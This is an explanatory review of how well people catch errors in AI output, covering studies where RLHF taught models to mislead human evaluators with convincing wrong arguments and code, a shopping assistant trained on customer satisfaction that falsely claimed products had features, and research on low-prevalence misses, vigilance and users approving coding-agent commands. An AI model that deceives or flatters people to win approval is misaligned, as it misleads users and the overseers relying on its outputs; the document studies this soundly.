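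People then judged outputs for 250 questions or problems per task, from both before and after training, without knowing which version had produced each one. For QuALITY, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

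Training made people approve more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were barely more correct. Wen and colleagues also report a "false positive rate", the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, which is called the miss rate here. They calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a difference in question difficulty cannot explain the change.

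| Setting | Change in approval | Miss rate | All mistaken judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before the training. They still used the full three minutes, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

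Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one case, an evaluator declared a program correct with 100% confidence after it passed the four tests the evaluator had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

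The researchers also ran a control with the same kind of training, but rewarded correct outputs directly. Correctness rose, and the miss rate increased much less than it had with the flawed reward, which points to the flawed reward as the cause.

### A dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found problems when they read and reran its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). During training on QuALITY, the software cut off each story after a few hundred tokens. In 86–88% of the examples, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story didn't contain enough to settle the question. The reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

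In most cases, the model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so an argument could earn a high score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the setup for the general reward. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts. They also gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

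To see which repair mattered, they brought back the missing-text problem and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories account for most of the improvement. Even so, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had in the original. The newer model or the added reasoning must have removed that worrying pattern, but they did not test which.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study in any setting, so their result shows that the repaired model gave more correct answers, but not whether people would miss fewer of its wrong ones. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues also did not retrain with the task-specific reward, which produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although that reward model lacked the story too. For APPS, they only inspected the setup. The software had cut short about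 a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

The original authors answered that training software often cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may face the same problem. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long text either. They stand by their claim that the experiment shows a model misleading people without anyone intending it. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention that stories were cut short or left out.

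The answer is more persuasive about the reward model than about the cut stories. Many raters can't check the facts, and a reward model without the source is a fair, if extreme, imitation of them. But a developer who wants correct answers has no reason to hide most of the text from the model, which removes the main reward for being right. The QuALITY results are best read as showing what training for approval can do under bad conditions, not how often ordinary training is that bad.

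The APPS result is less exposed to these objections, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward came from running real tests. However, it rests on ten evaluators, the change in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the reward imitated human approval instead of measuring it. The result does support a link between training and filtering, since a model that learned to pass two simple tests produced wrong programs that also passed the simple tests people wrote.

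Both sides agree that optimising for human feedback rewards misleading people. Chandna and colleagues call this clearly true and say it has happened in commercial systems that learned from users' reactions. They question how large the effect is when the feedback comes from paid raters.

### False claims from a model that had the facts

Missing information cannot explain the results in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), whose title uses Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. A language model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a particular feature but could see only the price. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's product data showed that the cheapest item had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't specify. They compared the small model Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded customer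 satisfaction.

When the data showed that the item lacked the feature, the assistant still claimed the item had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the data did not show whether the item had the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%, and replies that admitted uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They concluded that training had mainly weakened the link between those beliefs and what the model told the customer, rather than confusing it about the facts. This is stronger evidence than the QuALITY results provide that approval can lead a model away from answers it could have given.

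The setting still favoured that outcome, because customers are happiest to hear that the cheapest item has everything, and the training rewarded their immediate satisfaction, before a disappointed buyer could complain. Another language model, not people, classified the assistant's claims. The figures also count false claims, not how many of them customers missed, although a customer who sees only the price has no way to catch one.

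### Guessing instead of declining

The fall in admitted uncertainty matters for review because when a model declines to answer, the reviewer can see that something is missing and look it up. If the model guesses instead, the reviewer gets a draft that may be wrong, with no sign that it is.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families, released between 2020 and 2023, on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning any response that failed to answer. Later models, which had more training on instructions and human feedback, were correct more often, but they also gave many more wrong answers because they avoided fewer questions. GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question on these tasks.

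Much of the early avoidance came from raw models producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, rather than honestly admitting ignorance. Such text is as safe for a reviewer as a refusal, since nobody would mistake it for a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge the models' outputs. People reliably rejected wrong answers only on easy sums and on a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. On harder questions the models made more errors, but people did not reject more answers.

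The later models differed from the early ones in size, instruction training and safety training as well as human feedback, so the study cannot isolate the effect of that feedback. But it notes that developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues tracked wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses almost the same measure for current models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall. The firm's "hallucination rate" is a model's wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined.

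The rate now varies widely among the leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between two earlier OpenAI models, while accuracy rose slightly. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so the 51% figure isn't comparable with the November ones.

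These numbers are evidence against any claim that training must produce models that guess. Gemini 4 Carbon led the firm's overall ranking in October with one of the lowest rates, so a developer can build a capable model that declines to answer rather than guess. There is a good case that training for approval can make errors more plausible, but a weak one that it does so in every current model, because Wen, Liang and Zhou all studied older or much smaller models and developers' methods have changed.

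A rate of 59% is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12 of every 100 answers are therefore wrong, and in the other 9 cases the model declines or answers only in part. That makes its hallucination rate 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. If it guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon and still got 79% right, a reviewer would face about one wrong answer per 100 questions instead of 12, but would also have about 20 visible gaps to fill. The test covers factual recall, so the rates may be quite different for a model that drafts replies with access to a patient's chart.

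## How rare errors become harder to catch

The filter example in the last section assumed that the physician misses the same share of each kind of error no matter how few errors remain. Experiments on visual search give reason to doubt this. People searching for targets in a long series of pictures miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

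Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005. They asked people without special training to decide whether each picture contained a tool. The objects overlapped, much as they do in an X-ray of a suitcase, and each picture stayed up until the person answered. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that people missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) notes that false alarms also fell when tools were rare.

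### Radiologists and baggage screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to a hospital's screening workload. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months after the last case was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours, where half the cases had cancer.

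The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the base rate. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made radiologists more careful in the clinic. But people may try harder in a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Wolfe's suggestion that rarity might account for perhaps half of all misses in cancer screening rests largely on this comparison.

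Wolfe also reports similar effects among specialists who read cervical smears and among newly trained airport screeners. The evidence from working airports is less clear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) mentions a 95% miss rate among baggage screeners. Fortune (2015) reports the same figure for undercover tests in which US screeners failed to detect weapons and explosives in 67 of 70 attempts. In one attempt, officers patted a man down and missed a fake explosive taped to his back, which has little to do with searching an X-ray. The tests also had no comparison in which threats were common.

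Screeners do far better on the artificial threats that X-ray machines project into images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. These artificial threats may be easier to spot than one that someone has tried to hide, and projecting them makes threats less rare.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target if they rarely see it. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players caught 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. The rare items may also have been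 harder to recognise. Still, a physician who is well practised at correcting doses in AI drafts could miss the one draft a year that confuses two patients.

### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found signs that people miss rare targets both because they demand more evidence before flagging anything and because they give up the search too soon. As targets became rarer, people adopted a stricter criterion and took less time to decide that a picture contained no target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change, nor did the time they took to find a target.

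Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that people set one threshold for how suspicious an object must look and another for how long to keep searching. In the worked case, a physician who rarely meets a wrong draft might accept a dose that looks slightly high, and might also stop reading after the second paragraph. Lowering the threshold for suspicion would fix only the first habit, because the physician would still miss errors in the unread text.

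Studies of eye movements support the idea that people stop searching early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that many of the resulting misses happen because people never look at the target.

Peltier and Becker found large differences between people. They asked 141 students to find a letter T among 24 similar shapes, with a target in either 50% or 10% of the displays. Their average score (the catch rate minus the false alarm rate) fell from 0.56 to 0.40 when targets were rare. Students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to score much better (a correlation of 0.79). This is consistent with people missing targets because they stop searching too soon, but it doesn't prove that making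 a hasty student search longer would help.

Another proposed cause is that, after dozens of "absent" answers, people might press that key out of habit even though they have seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer, but Peltier and Becker note that later experiments failed to replicate this. Attention can also drift during a long run of harmless items, which the next section covers.

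*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison is between a condition where 40–60% of displays contained a target and one where 1–30% did. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is the difference in standard deviations of the participants' scores, corrected for small samples.

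The criterion was much stricter when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% CI from −2.14 to −1.46). The value is negative because the researchers subtracted the rare condition from the common one. Sensitivity did not differ significantly (g = 0.13, 95% CI from −0.11 to 0.37). The criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

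A g of 1.80 is very large, but it does not mean that the threshold c moved by 1.80 on the suspicion scale. A modest shift gives a large g if the people in an experiment have similar criteria. Smaller studies also tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when unimpressive results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between tasks are a more likely explanation for the pattern than unpublished results. They expect the criterion to be stricter in nearly any new study of this kind, with a predicted range for g from −3.50 to −0.10.

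The result for sensitivity is a little puzzling, because people who stop early should find it harder to tell pictures with targets from pictures without. The predicted range for a new study runs from a rise of 0.66 to a fall of 0.92, so early stopping may well reduce sensitivity in some tasks even if the average doesn't show it. Reviewing a long document could be one of those tasks, because there is more to skip.

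### When rarity makes people flag more

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people single dots in shades from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% over the session, people began to call some ambiguous dots blue. When threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people also broadened their idea of what counted as one. This is called prevalence-induced concept change.

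In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that feedback can determine which effect occurs. They repeated the dot task, cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. When people learned after every answer whether they had been right, they called fewer dots blue once blue was rare. Without that feedback, they called more dots blue. Sensitivity stayed about the same in both cases.

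Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people notice about their own answers. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, and they become more cautious about answering "blue". Without feedback, they notice only that they keep answering "not blue", so they may suspect that they have become too strict and try to compensate.

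This explanation does not cover every task. The results so far, as Lyu and Caruso and their colleagues describe them, look like this:

| Task | With feedback after each answer | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging single colours or shapes | People flag less | People flag more |
| Matching fingerprints | Examiners flag less | No clear change |
| Spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells | People flag less | No clear change |
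| Searching cluttered images | People flag much less | People flag less, by a smaller margin |

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial increased the shift in criterion by 0.97 standard deviations, although the estimate is imprecise (0.08 to 1.86). They warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right.

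A physician reviewing AI drafts gets little feedback, which suggests a smaller shift than in the laboratory. But a physician who holds back a correct draft and checks the chart learns within minutes that it was fine, and may never hear about a wrong draft they sent. Someone who learns of every false alarm and almost no misses has reason to start needing more evidence before treating a draft as suspicious, and nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers do this.

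Concept change seems more likely when the category has no clear boundary. Reviewers who check drafts for a cold tone might start objecting to milder and milder examples as the drafts improve. The question of whether ibuprofen is safe for this patient leaves no room for that kind of drift, but reviewers may still change how much doubt they think justifies opening the chart.

### The best criterion for a rare error

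Becoming stricter when errors are rare can be reasonable. Evans and colleagues call this response "probably adaptive" in most of life and give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer. The model from the first section can show how strict a reviewer should be.

Suppose a draft raises suspicion x. Write φ(x) for the height of the standard bell curve at x, so that correct drafts have height φ(x) and wrong drafts φ(x − d′). With a base rate of p, wrong and correct drafts with this level of suspicion occur in the proportion p × φ(x − d′) to (1 − p) × φ(x). Approving the draft risks the cost of a miss, and flagging it risks the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

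p × φ(x − d′) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × φ(x) × cost of a false alarm

Moving the curves to one side and everything else to the other gives

φ(x − d′) / φ(x) > β, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left-hand side is how many times likelier this level of suspicion is for a wrong draft than for a correct one. For two bell curves of equal width it equals e raised to the power d′x − d′²/2. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best criterion, above which the reviewer should flag:

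c* = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

When errors are rare, (1 − p)/p is large, so β and c* rise. When a miss costs more, they fall. Take a reviewer with d′ = 2 who checks 1,000 drafts:

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion c* | Miss rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 421 of 500 | 79 | 84% |
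| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 90% | 1 of 10 | about 0.5 | 67% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 16% | 8 of 10 | 157 | 5% |

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and 1% of drafts contain an error, this reviewer makes the fewest mistakes with a criterion that misses 90% of the errors. The total is then about 9.5 misses and false alarms per 1,000 drafts. Keeping the old criterion of 1.0 would produce about 159, nearly all of them false alarms. Approving every draft unread would produce 10, so the review is hardly worth doing.

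Weighting misses and false alarms equally makes no sense for a draft that could cause a serious bleed. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this ratio exactly offsets the rarity of errors, so β is 1 again and the reviewer misses 16% of errors, as before. But the reviewer flags about 165 drafts to catch 8 errors, so only 5% of the flags are right, even though the criterion is the best one available.

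Only better sensitivity lets a reviewer catch more errors while raising fewer false alarms. With the same base rate and the same weighting of misses against false alarms, a reviewer with d′ = 3 would catch 9 of the 10 errors and raise 66 false alarms, so 12% of the flags would be correct. A reviewer with d′ = 4 would raise about 22 false alarms, and 30% of the flags would be correct. If the remaining errors were more plausible and d′ fell to 1, the reviewer would catch 7 errors and raise 305 false alarms, and 2% of the flags would be correct.

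The physician and the patient may also weigh false alarms and misses differently. A false alarm takes up the physician's time today, while a miss mostly harms the patient, possibly later. A criterion for raising an alarm that suits a busy reviewer can therefore be far too strict for patients, even when no one is careless or irrational.

The radiologists shifted their criterion much less than the formula would suggest if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Their catch and false alarm rates imply a criterion of about 0.8 in the clinic and 0.6 in the laboratory. Their d′ was also lower in the clinic (1.4 against 1.8), though with 50 cancers that could be chance. By the formula, their clinical criterion makes sense if a missed cancer is about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, and their laboratory criterion if it is less than twice as bad. Perhaps missing a cancer mattered less to them when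 there was no patient. Or perhaps they did not adjust fully to such different base rates, in which case the laboratory criterion was too strict, or the clinical one too loose, for any fixed weighting of misses against false alarms.

### When fewer errors still means fewer misses

A better AI model makes fewer mistakes, but reviewers may then miss a larger share of them. The number that gets through is the number of errors multiplied by the miss rate, so it falls only if errors decline by a larger factor than the miss rate rises. For a reviewer with d′ = 2 who treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly and always uses the best criterion, the numbers per 1,000 drafts are:

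| Errors in the drafts | Miss rate | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 16% | 79 |
| 350 | 24% | 86 |
| 200 | 38% | 76 |
| 100 | 54% | 54 |
| 50 | 68% | 34 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |

Cutting errors from 500 to 350 makes the outcome slightly worse, because the reviewer relaxes faster than the model improves. Even a cut from 500 to 200 barely helps. Below 200 errors, the total falls steadily, but always by less than the errors do. Cutting errors tenfold, from 100 to 10, improves the outcome for patients only sixfold.

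A miss rate can't go above 100%, which limits how much worse review can get as errors become rarer. If a reviewer misses 16% of errors, a new model that makes fewer than 16% as many errors is certain to leave fewer in the approved drafts, even if the reviewer then catches none of them. If the reviewer already misses two thirds, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did, the miss rate has less room to rise, and any cut in errors of more than a third is enough.

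In the experiments, the total number of missed targets falls sharply as targets become rarer. At the miss rates Wolfe and his colleagues measured in 2005, people checking 1,000 pictures would miss 35 targets if half the pictures had one, and 3 if 1% did. At the radiologists' miss rates, the totals would be 60 and 3. In both cases, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rare, but the drop in the number of targets more than made up for it.

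These totals hold only if the number of drafts and the harm from each error stay the same. A clinic that trusts a better model might use it for ten times as many messages, or for ones where an error would do more harm. Patients could then be worse off even though the model had improved and reviewers had not changed their behaviour.

### From X-rays to emails, text and code

Most of this evidence comes from experiments with pictures, but the stricter criterion isn't limited to vision. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which people listened or watched for occasional signals, and the frequency of the signals affected the criterion there too. The cost argument also applies to any uncertain decision.

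The closest experiment to office work tested people on phishing emails, which imitate legitimate ones. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people 300 emails in a simulated inbox, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell roughly logarithmically, so each halving of the attack rate reduced it by about the same amount. The researchers called this a "prevalence paradox", because an automatic filter that removes most attacks makes people worse at spotting the rest.

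The paradox is the filter example from the last section with a changing miss rate, but there is little evidence of how large the effect is. The security company Kaspersky notes that the study's participants were 33 students. Each person in the 1% group saw three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, that group's result is based on about 33 attacks. The study makes it plausible that rarity matters for email, but an employer can't use it to predict how many more attacks will get through.

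Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare. But the professionals had to compare faces, which is closer to visual search than to reading. In Levari's study, participants had to read research proposals, and the rarity of unethical ones made them object more. What counts as unethical is a matter of degree, and participants got no feedback, so that result may have little bearing on factual errors. Still, it shows that rarity need not make people more lenient towards text.

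Comparable experiments seem to be missing for fact-checking, code review and the review of AI drafts. They would have to show people the same errors among few and among many correct items. This would take a lot of reviewers' time, because at an error rate of 1% a physician would have to read 1,000 drafts to see 10 errors. The effect could also be larger or smaller in reading than in searching a picture. It could be larger because a hurried reviewer can approve a long text after reading one paragraph. It could be smaller when a reviewer runs a program's tests, since they will see a failure however rare failures are.

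Errors were common in all the experiments on AI output described earlier. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) in Biro and colleagues' study were wrong, and the models in Steyvers and colleagues' study got between 37% and 50% of the questions wrong. If rarity affects reviewers of text as it affects radiologists, people who check a system that is wrong in one of every 100 drafts will miss a larger share of its errors than those studies suggest.

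## How attention and scrutiny fall over a run of approvals

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer gives every draft the same attention. But a physician might read the first ten replies of the morning closely and skim the fortieth, and after six months of good drafts might skim from the start. Within a session, people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Over weeks or months, people scrutinise requests less because many similar ones turned out to be harmless, which is called habituation. A rest should reverse the vigilance decrement but not habituation, since a physician who returns on Monday is fresh but still remembers the good drafts. Both can add to the low-prevalence effect, because when errors are rare, reviewers see long runs of drafts with nothing to catch.

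### Mackworth's clock test

Research on vigilance began with British airborne radar observers, who spent long wartime flights over the Bay of Biscay watching for German submarines. Despite their training and motivation, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. As *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts, the Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the results in 1948.

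In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a simple imitation of a radar screen that Mackworth built. A 6-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step per second. Participants had to report whenever it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, so about 1% of the movements were signals.

Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline usually ended within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes.

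Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Others watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. They received only one call, after an hour, in which they were urged to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. A third group learned in advance that more signals would come while an aircraft on a second display crossed a "danger zone", but this made no difference.

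Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 later studies and found that the decline was small for stationary signals, such as a change in a light's brightness. It was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner considered the evidence poor because most experimenters had given participants little practice and had not properly measured how well they detected the signals when fresh, so it was hard to tell how much their detection had declined.

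### The dispute over the cause

In the bell-curve model, a person who catches fewer signals either has a stricter criterion (c) or has become less able to tell signals from everything else (d′). The model doesn't explain why either change happens. Resource theories hold that close monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental effort. Another view is that people's minds wander because the task is dull. A third proposal is that people expect too many signals at first and respond less as they learn the true rate, which would explain a stricter criterion. The effect of the telephone call is hard to explain with a simple resource theory, because the call told people to try harder but gave them no rest.

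Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the argument over criterion (c) and sensitivity (d′) back to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion becomes stricter during a watch, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity falls. In the 1970s, Parasuraman tried to reconcile such results by proposing that sensitivity fell only in tasks where events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. But in 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many outside Parasuraman's category.

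Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss of sensitivity is an illusion. When people become stricter about what they report, they should catch fewer signals and also raise fewer false alarms. But in most vigilance tasks people raise almost no false alarms from the start, so only their catches can fall noticeably, and d′, the measure of sensitivity, falls with them. To test this, the researchers asked people to watch for words naming four-legged animals and added other animals as lures to provoke false alarms. When they compared only the targets with the lures, people still became stricter, but their sensitivity did not fall.

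Lapses of attention can create the same illusion. The physician from the first section, with d′ = 2.5 and c = 1.5, catches 84% of wrong drafts and flags 7% of correct ones. Suppose that late in the morning this physician approves 30% of drafts unread and reads the rest as carefully as before. The catch rate falls to 59% and the false alarm rate to 4.7%, and the formulas then give d′ = 1.9 and c = 1.7. The physician appears to have become worse at telling wrong drafts from correct ones and more reluctant to flag, although neither is true for the drafts they read.

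Some recent analyses estimate lapses separately from criterion and sensitivity. The first found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that later analyses found only the stricter criterion and more lapses. Klein and Feltmate accept that lapses and very low false alarm rates can distort d′, but they think it would be wrong to rule out a real loss of sensitivity in some tasks. They also don't expect any single theory to explain the whole decline.

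Lapses in attention matter because they let errors through whether or not they are plausible. If the physician doesn't read a draft, a garbled dose gets through as easily as a plausible but wrong one.

### Whether dull experiments exaggerate the decline

Watching Mackworth's clock is more monotonous than most jobs. *In Search of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that laboratories partly create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to monitor something they would otherwise stop watching.

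People can do much better on more realistic tasks. Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977), in *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, had 48 students monitor a simulated air traffic display for two hours. Each had to spot 40 occasions when an aircraft's altitude reading changed to 999. The reading stayed at 999 for up to a minute, and the students together missed one of the 1,920 signals. Students watching four or eight aircraft didn't slow down significantly over the two hours, but those watching 16 did, mainly because their slowest responses became slower. This pattern fits occasional lapses of attention.

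The altitude reading stayed on the screen, as an AI draft does, while a skipped step on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment. Klein and Feltmate note that the psychologist Donald Broadbent expected no decline in detection for signals that last, which is some reason to doubt that reviewers of text lose accuracy as quickly as people watching Mackworth's clock did. But a lasting signal helps only while someone keeps looking, and a physician can press "send" after reading the first paragraph, whereas the students had to watch until the session ended.

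Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four in real working conditions. In one, radar operators' performance declined after 30 minutes when searching for submarines and after 45 when searching for aircraft. In another, 16 radar operators showed no decline. A clinic therefore can't assume that its reviewers will start to miss more after half an hour, as people did in the clock test.

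### How much mind wandering explains

The last section described people missing rare targets because they adopt a stricter criterion and stop searching early. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also miss them because their thoughts drift. They analysed data from 60 people who searched online for a T of a particular colour among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and in 50% for the other. Each person completed 1,420 searches, and a quarter of these were followed by a question about whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. Participants weren't told whether their answers were right, so being told of a mistake couldn't prompt them to report mind wandering.

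People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the difference was larger in the group that rarely saw a target. That group also reported more mind wandering in the searches that contained a target. The best of the statistical models tested to explain the misses included mind wandering but not how common targets were, and models without mind wandering did far worse.

Dewis and colleagues conclude that rare targets make people's minds wander, which causes many of the misses, and that rarity probably also has some effect of its own. Their best model left out rarity, but it beat the models that included it by only a small margin, and one of their analyses still found a direct effect of rarity on misses.

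Response times support this more modest conclusion. When targets were rare, people were quicker to decide that a display contained none. Mind wandering slowed that decision, so it can't be why people cut their searches short.

The experiment also doesn't fully establish that mind wandering causes misses, because the researchers assigned people to rare or common targets but not to wandering or concentrating. Tiredness, for example, might make a participant both daydream more and miss more targets. The frequent questions about mind wandering may also have pulled people's attention back to the task, in which case the study understates the problem.

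### Approving a coding agent's commands

A coding agent that asks permission before each command gives its user a long run of requests to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

We can't learn much from the 97% approval rate for commands alone, since most commands are harmless. The same users reject 39% of plans, so they readily object to other things. But someone may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors. A clearer sign of weariness is that 25% of interactive sessions begin with permission requests switched off.

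To measure how often people miss a dangerous request, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the request.

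| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). Early in a session, they stopped about 17% of commands, but after 50 or more requests the testers stopped only about 5%. The automatic check's rate did not change with session length.

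The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but each tester saw only one such command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest. Even if the whole fall reflects declining scrutiny, it explains only a small part of the problem, because testers were already missing 83% of the dangerous commands early on. It also doesn't show whether fatigue or habituation was responsible, since both build up over a session. Testing the same people again after a night's sleep would help separate the two, because fatigue should have passed by then.

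Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default in its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have had the opposite effect. The announcement also doesn't report how often testers or the automatic check stopped harmless commands in the experiment, so the check's higher catch rate could partly reflect a greater readiness to stop commands of any kind.

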